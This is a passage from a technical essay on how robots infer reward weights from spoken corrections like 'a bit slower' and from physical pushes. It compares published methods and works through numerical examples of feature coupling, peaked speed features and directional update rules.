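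Larger corrections are more reliable evidence of direction. A person whose best speed is 0.95 gains little when the machine slows down from 1, so under the Boltzmann model they will say "faster" by mistake fairly often. A person whose best speed is 0.3 will rarely do so. "Much slower" is therefore better evidence than "a bit slower" that the best speed is below 1. The machine should treat the reliability of the direction separately from how far below 1 the best speed lies.

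Yang and colleagues' shared space mixes the two. Their training penalty keeps every remark's vector close to length 1, which leaves little room for length to express size. Their training sentences also don't link "much" to a larger change. For the button-pressing arm, "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower" is in the same list as "Move faster", and the simulated user picks sentences about a feature at random, whatever the size of the gap.

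Letting the vectors vary in length would not be enough with a linear reward. The probability of a remark is then σ(w · ψ), so halving the length of ψ moves the probability towards one half. "A bit slower" would be weaker evidence for slowing down, but it still would not indicate that the best speed is nearby. Varying the length could help if the reward is curved. In the earlier example with reward −4s², a full step of "slower" from 0.3 overshot the preferred speed, which gave the remark a probability of 17 percent. A step of 0.3 for "a bit slower" lands on the preferred speed and raises the probability to 59 percent.

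### A small change in weights can produce a large change in motion

All these methods assume that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the motion. This holds in the running example because the best speed, a/b, varies smoothly with a and b. It can fail for a machine that, like the kitchen robot, chooses from a list of stored motions.

Suppose there are three motions, each with a score for slowness and a score for progress on the task:

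| Motion | Slowness | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 4 | 5 |
| Slow | 10 | 0 |

Let p be the weight on slowness and q the weight on progress, both positive. The rewards are 10q for the fast motion, 4p + 5q for the medium one and 10p for the slow one. The medium motion beats the fast one only if 4p > 5q, or p > 1.25q. It beats the slow one only if 5q > 6p, or p less than about 0.83q. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

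With q = 1, the machine picks the fast motion when p is 0.99 and the slow one when p is 1.01. A user who sees the fast motion and says "a bit slower" wants the medium one, but no change in the weights will produce it. If the machine shifts the weights slightly, either nothing happens or the robot jumps to its slowest motion. The direction is right in both cases, as the law of supply guarantees, but the machine can't control how much the motion changes.

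This happens because the medium motion lies below the straight line between the other two. At a slowness of 4, the line gives a progress of 6, but the medium motion has only 5. If its progress were 7, any p between 0.75q and about 1.17q would select it. The problem depends on the available motions as well as the weights, so a designer can't rule it out by choosing smaller steps.

A machine can at least detect the problem before it moves, by trying several sizes of shift and running the planner for each one. It can then keep the shift whose planned change in speed best fits "a bit". If every shift leads to no change or to a drastic one, it can tell the user so or add a constraint. In the example, requiring slowness to be at least 3 leaves the medium and slow motions, and a machine that then maximises progress picks the medium one, which a weighted sum can't select.

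### Fixed factors in a constraint

Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023), in *ChatMPC*, let users change such a constraint by talking to the robot. A simulated cleaning robot drives to a goal while avoiding a vase and a toy. For each obstacle, h is the squared distance to its centre minus the square of a safety margin, so h is positive outside the margin. The planner has to satisfy

next h ≥ (1 − γ) · current h

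where γ is a separate number for vases and for toys. With γ = 0.4, the robot must keep at least 60 percent of h at each time step. With γ = 0.2 it must keep 80 percent, so it approaches the obstacle more gradually and tends to stay farther away.

A sentence classifier turns each remark into a marker of −1, 0 or +1 for each kind of obstacle, and the update is

new γ = 2^marker · old γ

"Separate from the vase" halves the vase's γ from 0.4 to 0.2, and "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" doubles the toy's from 0.4 to 0.8. In both simulated rooms, the robot's path moved away from the vase and then towards the toy. The changes persist after the current task, as a learned reward would.

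The factor of 2 is the same for every remark. In the training examples, "It is too close to the vase" and "Please separate from the vase" get the same marker. "You do not need to care about the vase" and "You do not have to care about the vase so much" also share a marker, although the first means that no caution is needed and the second that less is needed. Each remark therefore sets only the direction of the update, and the designers chose the step size.

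The fixed factor also lets repeated remarks raise γ without limit, which matters for safety. If the user repeated the remark about the toy, γ would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. The inequality would then allow the next h to be as low as −0.6 times the current one, which is inside the safety margin. *InstructMPC* (2025) criticises ChatMPC for having no theoretical performance guarantees, and this example shows why accumulated changes would need a limit even if every remark were sensible.

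### Asking a language model for the number

Early attempts to have language models choose the size went badly. In *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control* (2024), a model misinterpreted most commands to a small wheeled robot that didn't include quantities, and did much better when the commands included numbers. Its response to a command to move an arm up was a question about how far to move it.

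In *VoicePilot*, Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to a feeding robot. They first let the model set the speed anywhere from 0 to 80 degrees per second, but the resulting changes were unpredictable and confused users. A scale from 0 to 5 made the changes more consistent but allowed fewer possible sizes. Eleven older adults then tried the system, and six of them succeeded with their first command when asked to get a scoop of food quickly. Padmanabha and colleagues concluded that modifiers mean different things to different users and that a robot should ideally learn each user's meaning.

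Describing each number a model may change can also give it a sense of scale. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model the name, valid range and default value of each weight in a driving controller's cost function. This makes absurd values less likely, but the model still has to interpret "slightly" within that range.

Tabach tested this decision by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and having it set the share of time for innovation. He used ten modifiers, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs. About half the runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, and the rest used 0.7, which makes it more varied.

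When the request didn't mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different median answers at temperature zero. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 percent. "Dramatically" and "drastically" gave 70 percent. The order was broadly as expected, but "moderately" gave 45 percent, less than "slightly". The higher temperature produced six different medians and a similar pattern.

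The 50 percent figure is hard to interpret. The model didn't know the current share, so it couldn't work out what a slight increase would be. Tabach also didn't test a request with no modifier, so 50 percent may have been the model's answer to any request for more.

Corrections to a robot are closer to Tabach's other condition, in which the request stated the current share. There the starting share accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the word did. This is partly because Tabach measured the final share, not the change. A model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "substantially" would be consistent, but its final shares would depend heavily on the starting point.

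When the starting share was 0 or 5 percent, the strong words led to final shares about 40 points higher than the weak ones. From 50 percent the difference was 5 points, and from 75 percent each of the ten words gave a median final share of 80 percent. The words therefore largely determined the size of the change when there was plenty of room, but their effect faded well before the limit. For starting shares up to 25 percent, the word explained 65.3 percent of the variation and the starting share explained 12.5 percent.

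When it started near the limit, at 89 percent, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs at temperature zero. It made small increases for every word up to "moderately", but never acted on "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It acted on "dramatically" in one of 30 runs and on "drastically" in 28 of 30, usually going to about 91 percent. Tabach suggests that it treated "drastically" as "as much as possible", which it could still do. A robot that behaved this way could make a small change for a weaker word and none for a stronger one.

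Tabach tested one small model on one office-planning task, and only with requests for increases. He had no human answers for comparison, so it's possible that people compress the differences between these words in the same way. The model set a quantity that the request named, whereas a language model that proposes reward weights must also predict how the planner will respond. His results are a reason to test a model's use of degree modifiers before relying on it, but they don't show how well a stronger model would choose weights.

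### Defaults and limits in physical assistance

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust a robot while it scratches, feeds or washes them. GPT-4.1 turns each remark into a multiplier for speed, force or attraction to a part of the body. By default, "faster" doubles the speed and "slower" halves it. The model is prompted to adjust these defaults for words such as "a little" and "way too", up to a factor of about 3.

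In BRIDGE, therefore, a plain "slower" means what "much slower" meant in the inequalities above. Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 2 because people could feel the difference during typical assistance. That is a sensible reason to change the motion by that much immediately, since a user who notices no change will repeat the correction, but it gives little reason to conclude that the user's preferred speed is at most half the current one.

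Mistakes in the size of a change are also easier to repair in BRIDGE. Changes accumulate, and the model sees the previous exchange, so a user can say "a little bit more" or "undo that". Two plain requests to go slower reduce the speed to a quarter, which is a larger reduction than a single remark can make. For safety, the robot never moves faster than 0.1 metres per second, whatever people say. It pauses for 1.7 seconds on average while it interprets a remark.

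Eighteen older adults tried BRIDGE on all three tasks. They moved the scratching tool to a marked spot and raised the feeding speed to three or four times its deliberately slow starting value. They also felt more in control than with a version that received their remarks but changed nothing. The study shows that a system with defaults, limits and follow-up remarks is usable. Wang and colleagues didn't compare remarks with and without degree modifiers, so the study doesn't show that the model's response to "a little" was the size people meant.

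People's satisfaction wouldn't settle that either. In the washing task, participants rated their success about as highly when the robot ignored them as when it obeyed, and some reported changes in force that had never happened. They could tell the difference in the scratching task, where stickers marked the target. To learn what people mean by "a bit slower", researchers would need a similar objective measure. They could record the remark, let the person adjust the speed until it felt right, and compare that speed with the original. Enough of these pairs would fill in the table of phrases and best speeds with real figures.

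## Spoken and physical corrections compared

A physical push has a measurable size and happens at a definite moment and place on the robot's path, details that a spoken correction like "a bit slower" leaves vague. But people can rarely change one thing about a moving arm without changing others, so the robot has to infer which changes they wanted. "Farther from the table" specifies the intended change, but not how much farther or along which part of the path.

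The size of a push is less informative than it looks. Bajcsy and colleagues multiply the force by one constant to get the bend in the planned path, then multiply the resulting change in features by another, the step size α, to get the change in the weights. The designer picks both constants. The arm also updates its weights at every time step while the contact lasts, so a long push changes them more than a short one. Two people who want the same path can produce different weights because one is stronger or slower to let go.

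The place and moment of a push are more reliable. The force enters the calculation at the time step when the person applies it, and the bend spreads smoothly along the path from there, so a push beside a laptop mainly changes the path near the laptop. But the bent path keeps the same end points and number of time steps as the original, so a person can't use a push to tell this robot to arrive later. The method therefore has no good way to express "slower", one of the simplest spoken corrections, by hand. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different way to infer the intended motion.

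A person who corrects a robot by pushing its arm can also feel how it responds, while a person who corrects it by speaking has to watch. Losey and colleagues could have saved computing time by replanning from wherever the arm had been pushed to, but they replanned the whole path from start to goal so that the arm would keep resisting when it was off its planned path. Without that resistance, people can't easily feel what the robot now plans to do or whether it needs another correction.

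### One push, two weights

Suppose a robot arm's reward has two features, distance to the table and speed, each scaled from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 1. Someone lifts the arm away from the table. This raises the distance feature by 0.3 but also slows the arm, which lowers the speed feature by 0.2. With a step size of 1, the rule for learning from pushes changes the weights to 1.3 for distance and 0.8 for speed.

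The person only wanted more distance from the table, but the arm will now also move more slowly where there is no table, because speed counts for less relative to smoothness or any other feature that slows the arm. Abi Nader and colleagues call this problem feature coupling.

If the person says "farther from the table" instead, the machine can raise the distance weight and leave the speed weight at 1. It needs a step size from another source, and a step of 0.3 would give the same distance weight as the push. The arm may still slow down near the table, since distance now counts for more relative to speed, but elsewhere its balance between speed and smoothness stays the same.

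Changing only one weight is an interpretation of the remark. The half-space derivation uses every feature that changes when the arm carries out the correction, so if moving farther away also slows the arm, speed enters the constraint too. Unlike a push, a spoken correction identifies the change the person asked for, so the machine can treat the other changes as side effects.

### Updating one feature at a time

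Bajcsy and colleagues' 2017 study couldn't show how serious this problem is. Ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm during 15-second motions. In each task the reward had only two features, one for velocity and one for whatever the robot was doing wrong, such as tilting the cup. Losey and colleagues later explained that a single adjustable weight was enough to describe each task. A clumsy push could therefore change that weight too much or too little, but it couldn't make the arm learn about the wrong feature.

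Within those limits, participants rated the learning robot well above the robot that gave way and then returned to its path. On seven-point scales, it scored 5.10 against 1.70 for understanding what they wanted, and 4.80 against 1.80 for collaboration. Predictability ratings did not differ significantly, at 4.70 for the learning robot and 4.90 for the other. People could teach the robot without being able to tell what it had learned. One participant remarked that if they pushed hard enough, the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

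In 2018 the same four researchers took up the problem of corrections that affect several features at once. In their abstract, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), they point out that real users' corrections don't isolate what they mean to change. They therefore assume that a person means to correct one feature at any given moment, and update only that feature's weight. The person can then correct another feature a moment later.

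Losey and colleagues give the reasoning behind the rule. For each weight i, let Jᵢ be the list of changes in the features that would follow if that weight rose slightly and the robot replanned. A person who wants to correct weight i should push in roughly that direction, so the model gives the observed feature change ΔΦ a probability of

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The robot picks the weight with the highest value. Computing Jᵢ during a push takes too long, so the method assumes that raising a weight mainly changes its own feature. The rule then simplifies to finding the feature that changed most and updating only its weight. This only makes sense if the features have comparable scales, so the method normalises them.

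In the example, the entries give the weights on distance and speed. The rule works when the push slows the arm a little but fails when it slows the arm a lot.

| Correction | Speed falls by 0.2 | Speed falls by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Push, all weights updated | 1.3 and 0.8 | 1.3 and 0.6 |
| Push, one weight updated | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| "Farther from the table" | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.3 and 1.0 |

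When speed falls by 0.4, the rule picks speed, and the robot learns nothing about the table. This error is partly due to the simplification. Suppose that raising the distance weight changes distance and speed in the proportions (1, −0.6), because this arm has to slow down to keep its distance, and that raising the speed weight changes them in the proportions (−0.6, 0.5). For a push that changes them by (0.3, −0.4), the full formula scores distance at 0.54 and speed at 0.38 in absolute value, so it correctly picks distance. The simplified rule picks speed because it ignores that the arm normally slows down as it moves away.

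### Tests of the one-feature rule

Losey and colleagues first compared the two update rules with a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table. When the person pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same result. The researchers then made the pushes noisy and biased, so that the person also tended to pull the cup towards their own body. Over 100 simulations, this person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, but only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Much of the extra effort went into undoing what the robot had mistakenly learned about closeness to people. The test favours the one-feature rule because only one weight was wrong at the start, but the mistake is realistic.

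Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm, which took a cup from them and put it on a table. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. In the second task, the one-feature rule learned weights significantly closer to the intended ones. Across both tasks it also made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned.

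In the simpler task, the one-feature rule disturbed the cup's angle less but ended up significantly further from the right height, which was the only thing people were trying to teach. Losey and colleagues call this surprising. The example above suggests one explanation. Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the rule would have attributed the correction at that moment to the angle and discarded the information about height.

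Neither the total force nor the time people spent pushing differed significantly between the rules. Participants knew which rule they were using and how it worked, so some of the benefit may come from people adapting their pushes to it. The result is still useful, since a manufacturer could also explain the rule to customers, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is a correct interpretation of the pushes people make naturally.

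Both rules treat each push as separate evidence, although a person who lifts the robot's arm and accidentally tilts the cup will often use the next push to straighten it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) models people as trading off immediate improvement against the robot's long-run performance, so the robot can use successive pushes to interpret one another. In remote and in-person experiments, users conveyed their aims best when the robot reasoned about the whole sequence. This approach seems more promising than a strict one-feature rule for people who know their first push was clumsy.

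None of these methods helps if the relevant feature is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm sideways so that it won't carry coffee over a laptop. A robot with no feature for distance to objects will attribute the push to some other feature and learn the wrong weights. The paper builds on earlier work in which the robot estimates how well its features explain a correction and updates its weights only if it is confident. Speech has an advantage because a person who says "farther from the laptop" has named the relevant feature, so the robot can check whether it has it.

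QuickLAP uses the person's own words to identify which feature they meant, instead of guessing. Abi Nader and colleagues cite the 2018 work for the idea that people correct a few things at a time, but their "pushes alone" baseline updates every weight, and they didn't test the one-feature rule. Pushes with a better update rule might therefore achieve some of the gain they report from adding speech, though probably not in scenes where the feature that changes most isn't the one the person meant.

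### Why helpful pushes shrink near the goal

Feature coupling is a problem with the direction of a push, whereas Jin and colleagues' objection concerns its size and would apply even to a machine with only one reward weight to learn.

As the motion improves, the range of helpful pushes shrinks. In the running example, where the preferred speed is 0.5, a push that slows the machine from 0.51 helps only if it reduces the speed by less than 0.02. Even a person with a steady hand, who can easily correct a large error, may make a small one worse.

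The mistake carries over into the weights. Suppose the machine moves at 0.6, with weights a = 0.6 and b = 1, and the step size is 1. A push down to 0.5 gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.055, so the best speed becomes 0.47. A push down to 0.3 gives a = 0.3 and b = 1.135, so the best speed becomes 0.26. The person who pushed the machine down to 0.3 knew that it was too fast, but their push left it farther from the speed they wanted than before.

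People probably push more gently as the motion improves, up to a point, but they have to judge the remaining error and control their hands well enough to match the push to it. Someone who says "slower" at 0.51 only has to notice that the machine is still too fast.

### Direction against size in simulation

Jin and colleagues tested this on the simulated pendulum they had used to check their cutting method. They compared that method with the rule for learning from pushes, using corrections of size 0.00125, 0.001 and 0.0008. Every correction pointed in a direction that lowered the true cost.

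The push rule learned quickly at first with the largest size, but after about 30 corrections its motion suddenly got much worse. This didn't happen with the middle size, and with the smallest size the rule learned slowly. The cutting method found the right weights and motion at all three sizes, in fewer corrections. The largest size was only about 1.6 times the smallest, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the push rule is sensitive to size and that people would find it hard to choose a suitable one.

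They attribute the late failure to over-correction, which fits the geometry. But the simulated person made corrections of the same size throughout a run, whereas a real person might push more gently near the goal. The step size was also fixed. For small corrections, the feature change is roughly proportional to the size of the correction, so reducing the step size over time should have much the same effect as pushing more gently. Each correction size also had its own random sequence of correction times. The experiment shows that a fixed push combined with a fixed step can become unstable, but it doesn't show that correction size is useless.

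At the two larger sizes, the push rule also settled on the wrong weights, though at the middle size it still reached the right motion. Jin and colleagues suggest that several sets of weights may produce the same best motion. This hardly matters for a robot that only repeats one task, but the wrong weights could matter when the task changes.

### The user study

The same comparison with people gave a much larger difference. Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's engineering college, 16 of them men, played two simulated games. In one they taught a two-jointed arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and in the other a drone to fly through a gate. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was in use. A round failed if the robot couldn't do the task after 20 corrections for the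 arm or 15 for the drone.

People gave all their corrections on a keyboard. The cutting method used only which key they pressed and when. Under the push rule, holding the key longer made the correction larger, up to a limit.

| Average result | Arm, direction only | Arm, with size | Drone, direction only | Drone, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |
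| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

The number of corrections is the most convincing result. With the directional method, people needed about a third as many for the arm and about a quarter as many for the drone, and both differences are far too large to be chance. In a survey afterwards, 10 of the 17 participants said that the robot using this method felt much "smarter".

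The evidence on success rates is weaker. Jin and colleagues report significant differences in both games, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.032. Their p-value for the arm matches a test for two separate groups, although the same people used both methods. The same test on the published averages and spreads for the drone gives a p-value slightly above 0.05. The limit of 15 corrections per round also affects the comparison. Successful drone rounds with the push rule took 12.2 corrections on average, so some failed rounds might have succeeded with a few more.

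A bigger difficulty is that the methods also update the weights differently. One keeps a region of possible weights and jumps to its centre after each cut, while the other takes a step in proportion to the feature change. In one recorded drone round, the weight on height could range from −8 to 8, with negative values favouring height because the weights belong to a cost. Two presses of "up" moved the weight from 0 to −3.99, halfway to the edge, and one press of "down" brought it back to −1.89. The designer's starting range set the size of these large early moves, however the person pressed the key.

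The advantage could therefore come from ignoring press length, from the cutting algorithm or from a well-chosen starting range. A version of the push rule that gave every press the same size could have helped separate these explanations. The keyboard may also account for some of the advantage, because holding a key longer is an unfamiliar way to express force and the player feels no resistance from the robot. People might judge the size of a push better with their hands on a real robot arm.

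The real drone test doesn't help to separate the explanations, because nobody flew the drone with the push rule. It does show that a correction made before a flight fails can still be useful. The pilot, a novice who had practised in simulation, needed three key presses. The drone missed the gate on the first flight and flew too low on the second. On the third, it triggered an emergency stop near the left post, but the novice had already pressed a key to steer it away. The machine used that press to update the weights, and the fourth flight succeeded.

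### The keys were not speech

Jin and colleagues give "go left" and "go right" as examples of directional corrections, but the participants in their study pressed keys instead of speaking. Each key stood for a fixed change in the motors' inputs, and the computer recorded the exact time step of each press. The study therefore does not show that spoken corrections work better than physical ones, since participants did not have to choose words and the computer did not have to interpret them.

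Unrestricted spoken corrections would have been harder for the robot to use in the games. The drone's features were its coordinates, their squares and its motor effort. None of them represented distance to the gate, so a designer would have had to translate "farther from the left post" into a change in the inputs before using it to rule out any reward weights. The study supports ignoring the size of a correction when people can't control it well, but it doesn't show that speaking is a better way to correct a robot than pushing.

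### Using one signal or both

Pushing alone is easiest to justify when the person can reach the robot, the reward has few features, and the correction applies to one part of the path. A push also needs no transcription, which saves time when a cup is already tipping. The robot can also apply a local correction more widely. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, where a person guided a robot away from a laptop, a robot that learned reward weights from the pushes followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections. A robot that only adjusted its path in response to the pushes needed more corrections and more effort.

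Speech alone makes more sense for a drone in flight, for a person who can't push, for a preference about timing, or when a push would change many features at once. But vague remarks are hard to interpret without physical information. QuickLAP's "language only" version still gave the language model information about what the push had changed. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld this information in simulation, the error rose substantially.

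Combining spoken and physical corrections should let each make up for what the other lacks. QuickLAP's study with non-experts supports this, since the combined version did better than either single-signal version. The simplest way to combine them, using speech to select the feature and the push to set the size of the change, may not be enough. With the simulated arm, using speech only to select features barely lowered the error, from 0.102 to 0.100.

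Context can also repair a misheard word. One participant in Abi Nader and colleagues' study pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin. That kind of error is easy to fix because the wrong word makes no sense in context. When a driver says "left" but means "right", the instruction still makes sense, so the movement of the wheel may be the only sign of the mistake.

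The driver who said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle made the opposite error. QuickLAP averages the two signals, whereas a cutting method would reveal the conflict. If distance is the only feature affected, the remark and the steering place the weights on opposite sides of the current estimate, so no weights satisfy both.

Noticing the conflict doesn't show which signal is wrong. Here the words are probably right, because people rarely say "stay away" when they mean "come closer", and a hand can easily slip on an unfamiliar wheel. But a driver might steer towards one obstacle to avoid something worse that the car hasn't detected. The car can respond to the wheel for now, within its safety limits, and leave the reward weights unchanged until the driver explains what they meant.

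## Where the best value lies in the middle

QuickLAP's simulated car has a speed feature that doesn't simply rise with speed. Abi Nader and colleagues define it as

1 − ((v − target)/target)²

where v is the car's speed and the designers choose the target. If the target is 10, a speed of 10 scores 1, speeds of 8 and 12 both score 0.96, and speeds of 5 and 15 both score 0.75. This is a peaked feature, one that scores highest at a middle value of the named quantity and falls off on both sides. Its weight controls how strongly the reward favours the target speed. A driver who says "slower" is talking about v, so the machine still has to work out what the remark means for the weight.

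### One word, two opposite changes

Suppose the car's reward is w·feature + p·v/10. Here w is the weight on the speed feature, and p stands for everything else in the reward that depends on speed. It is positive if the other concerns favour going faster, as when the passenger is late, and negative if they favour going slower, as when a lower speed leaves more room around cones. For positive w, setting the reward's slope to zero gives

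best speed = 10 + 5p/w

| Weight w | Best speed, p = 2 | Best speed, p = 0 | Best speed, p = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

If the car is moving at 12 and the driver says "slower", the machine should raise w. Raising w from 5 to 10 brings the speed down to 11. If the car is moving at 8, the same increase speeds it up to 9, so the machine should lower w instead.

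A rule that always lowers the weight on speed after the correction "slower" would raise the first car's speed from 12 to 14. The earlier counterexamples to this rule relied on several weights differing at once, but here the rule fails even though only w changes. The error is worse if w drops below zero, because a negative weight turns the peak into a minimum. With p = 2, a shift of −6 takes w from 5 to −1, and the car then drives as fast as it can.

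The law of supply still holds, since raising w from 5 to 10 raises the feature from 0.96 to 0.99 in both cars. But the law applies to closeness to the target, not to the quantity the driver named.

QuickLAP relies on a language model to choose the correct sign for the shift. The prompt helps by describing the feature as closeness to the desired speed limit, but a score of 0.96 fits both the car at 12 and the car at 8, and the published prompts list neither the car's speed nor the target. The driver's braking can supply the missing information. Braking from 12 to 11 raises the feature by 0.03, while braking from 8 to 7 lowers it by 0.05. If the driver says "slower" and the feature rises, the model can infer that the car was above its target. If the feature falls, the model should propose a negative shift, which the prompt's range of 0 to 6 may rule out.

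### A target that no weight can move

Getting the sign right doesn't help a driver who wants a speed of 7. For every positive w, the best speed is 10 when p = 0 and above 10 when p = 2.

The machine may not detect the problem, because each "slower" does reduce the speed slightly. If it doubles w each time, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, the speed falls from 12 to 11, 10.5 and 10.25. After three remarks, the car changes its speed much less readily to avoid a cone, and it is still more than 3 units too fast.

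A fixed target speed is reasonable if it represents a legal limit that drivers shouldn't be able to override with verbal corrections, but less reasonable if a passenger gets carsick and wants to go slower than the limit.

QuickLAP's lane feature has a similar form, peaking at the centre of the lane. If the feature measures distance from the centre of whichever lane the car is in, as its description suggests, the centres of the left and right lanes score the same. Then no weight on it would satisfy a driver who says "move to the right lane", as people did in the driving study.

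### Steps that pass the peak, and totals that hide it

A machine that interprets "slower" by constructing a slower motion must also choose how much slower to make it. A drop from 12 to 9 raises the feature to 0.99, a drop to 8 leaves it at 0.96, and a drop to 7 lowers it to 0.91. If the machine uses only this feature, the same correction can count as evidence for a higher weight, no change or a lower weight, depending on the size of the drop.

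QuickLAP can't change the weight on speed after the drop from 12 to 8, whatever the driver says. The driver has cut the speed by a third, but the feature change is zero, so the cap on shifts is zero too.

Adding up a feature over a whole motion causes a different problem. Suppose a car drives at 12 on an open stretch, where p = 2, and at 8 on an equally long stretch beside some cones, where p = −2. The driver wants it to go slower on the open stretch. If the machine evaluates the whole drive at one unit slower, the feature rises by 0.03 on the first stretch and falls by 0.05 on the second. The total falls, so the machine lowers the weight. With w = 2.5, the car drives at 6 beside the cones but speeds up to 14 on the open stretch, where the driver wanted it to slow down.

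This should matter less for QuickLAP, which plans only five time steps ahead, than for an arm that plans its whole path in advance. Recording when the person spoke would help, because the machine could then model a change at that moment only. Even then, one weight controls the speed on both stretches. Raising w to 10 gives speeds of 11 and 9, so a driver who was happy with 8 beside the cones would now object to 9.

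### The local slope still gives a valid cut

Jin and colleagues' half-space avoids the sign error because it uses the slope of each feature at the current motion. At speed 12, slowing slightly raises the speed feature at a rate of 0.04 and lowers v/10 at a rate of 0.1. If slowing down improves the person's true reward, their weights satisfy

0.04w − 0.1p > 0, or w > 2.5p

At speed 8, slowing lowers both quantities, and the constraint becomes

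−0.04w − 0.1p > 0, or w < −2.5p

With p = 2 in the first car and p = −2 in the second, these give w > 5 and w < 5, matching the table. Nobody has to decide in advance whether "slower" means more or less weight.

The constraint determines only which small changes count as improvements. If a reward has several peaks, the constraint points uphill from the current motion, and a better peak may lie in the other direction. It also can't create a preference that the features don't allow. In the car example with p = 0, the speed feature is flat at 10, so "slower" gives the constraint 0 > 0, which no weight satisfies. The machine can use this contradiction to detect that its features can't explain the remark. With p = 2, the warning sign is less obvious because w keeps rising while the speed barely changes.

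### Adding the plain quantity as a feature

The simplest fix is to add speed itself as a feature with its own weight. In the example, the machine can then learn p. With w = 5 and p = −3, the best speed is 7.

Expanding the square shows why this works. With a target of 10, QuickLAP's speed feature equals v/5 − v²/100. Adding a plain speed feature therefore lets the machine weight v and v² separately, as in the running example, where the best speed is a/b. Changing the weight on v can then move the peak to any speed, so the original target no longer limits what the machine can learn.

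Jin and colleagues did this in their games. Each coordinate of the drone's position appeared in the cost both plain and squared, and they recommend general polynomial features like these when a designer doesn't know which features are good. For a cost of c·h² + d·h, where h is height, the lowest point is at h = −d/(2c). In the drone round described earlier, this preferred height went from 0 to about 4 metres and then back to 1.8. It had reached about 2.05 metres by the time the drone succeeded, after two more corrections to its tilt. (The drone didn't simply fly at that height, since it also had to start at 5 metres, land on the ground and limit its effort.)

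This is good evidence that people can teach a middle value through opposite corrections, although they gave those corrections with key presses. The designers still had to choose a range of weights that kept those on the squared terms from going below zero, because a negative weight would have made the best height the worst.

Richer features also require more corrections. Under Jin and colleagues' bound, with the settings from the pendulum example, the maximum number of corrections rises from 29 for three weights to 129 for six. Adding products of features, such as speed times distance to the table, would raise it further. A squared term also lowers the reward equally on both sides of its peak, but someone might mind driving 2 units too fast much more than 2 units too slow.

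A language model could add the missing feature only when a remark calls for it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the model first checks whether the existing features cover the person's correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. For "slower", the model might wrongly treat an existing feature about speed as sufficient. The 0 > 0 constraint would be a more reliable trigger when it applies. The new feature should be plain speed, because a fixed target would require a number that the person hasn't given.

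### Letting the reward curve

A nonlinear reward can peak at a middle value without the designer choosing squared terms in advance. The neural network that Yang and colleagues use could learn such a peak, but nothing in its training favours a middle value, and the fixed step causes problems near the peak.

*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) applies a more constrained version to heating. It models how much an occupant likes each indoor temperature with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Earlier research suggests that the preference curve has a single maximum and that people rarely prefer extreme temperatures. The model builds this in by adding artificial observations of the curve's slope, then updates the distribution with the occupant's answers.

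Comparative corrections would fit this model well. "Warmer" at 20 degrees means the curve is rising there, and "cooler" at 24 means it is falling, so the peak lies between them. The two remarks support each other, unlike "slower" and "faster" in the linear version of Yang and colleagues' shared space. The curve can also fall more steeply on one side than the other. The method is attractive for one quantity, such as temperature or speed, but extending it to many interacting features would require further assumptions.

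### Learning the target from "more" and "less"

Another option is to treat the remark as evidence about the target itself. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) does this for properties such as step size and softness of movement.

Their main method trains two networks before any user arrives. Developers first rank clips of behaviour by how much of each property the clips show, and one network learns from these rankings to score motions. This network uses the Bradley–Terry model, but the winner of each comparison is the motion with more of the property, whether or not anyone prefers it. The second network is the reward, and it takes a list of target scores as an extra input. To train it, a program takes the targets from one clip and compares two others. The clip whose scores are closer to the targets should get the higher reward, so the reward peaks at the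 targets, wherever they are set.

The machine can then find a user's target by binary search. It starts with the lowest and highest scores in the clips as its bounds and shows a motion at the midpoint. If the user asks for an increase, the midpoint becomes the lower bound, and if they ask for a decrease, it becomes the upper bound. This is the procedure from the cutting-plane example with speeds of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, applied directly to the target. The sign error can't occur because the machine never translates "slower" into a change of weight.

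Guan and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with nine properties in total. For each task, they drew 20 random targets and had a program give the feedback. They also tested a second method that makes the smallest noticeable change in the requested direction, as well as ordinary learning from choices between pairs of motions. The table shows the share of targets reached and the average number of replies in successful trials.

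| Task | Binary search | Smallest change | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
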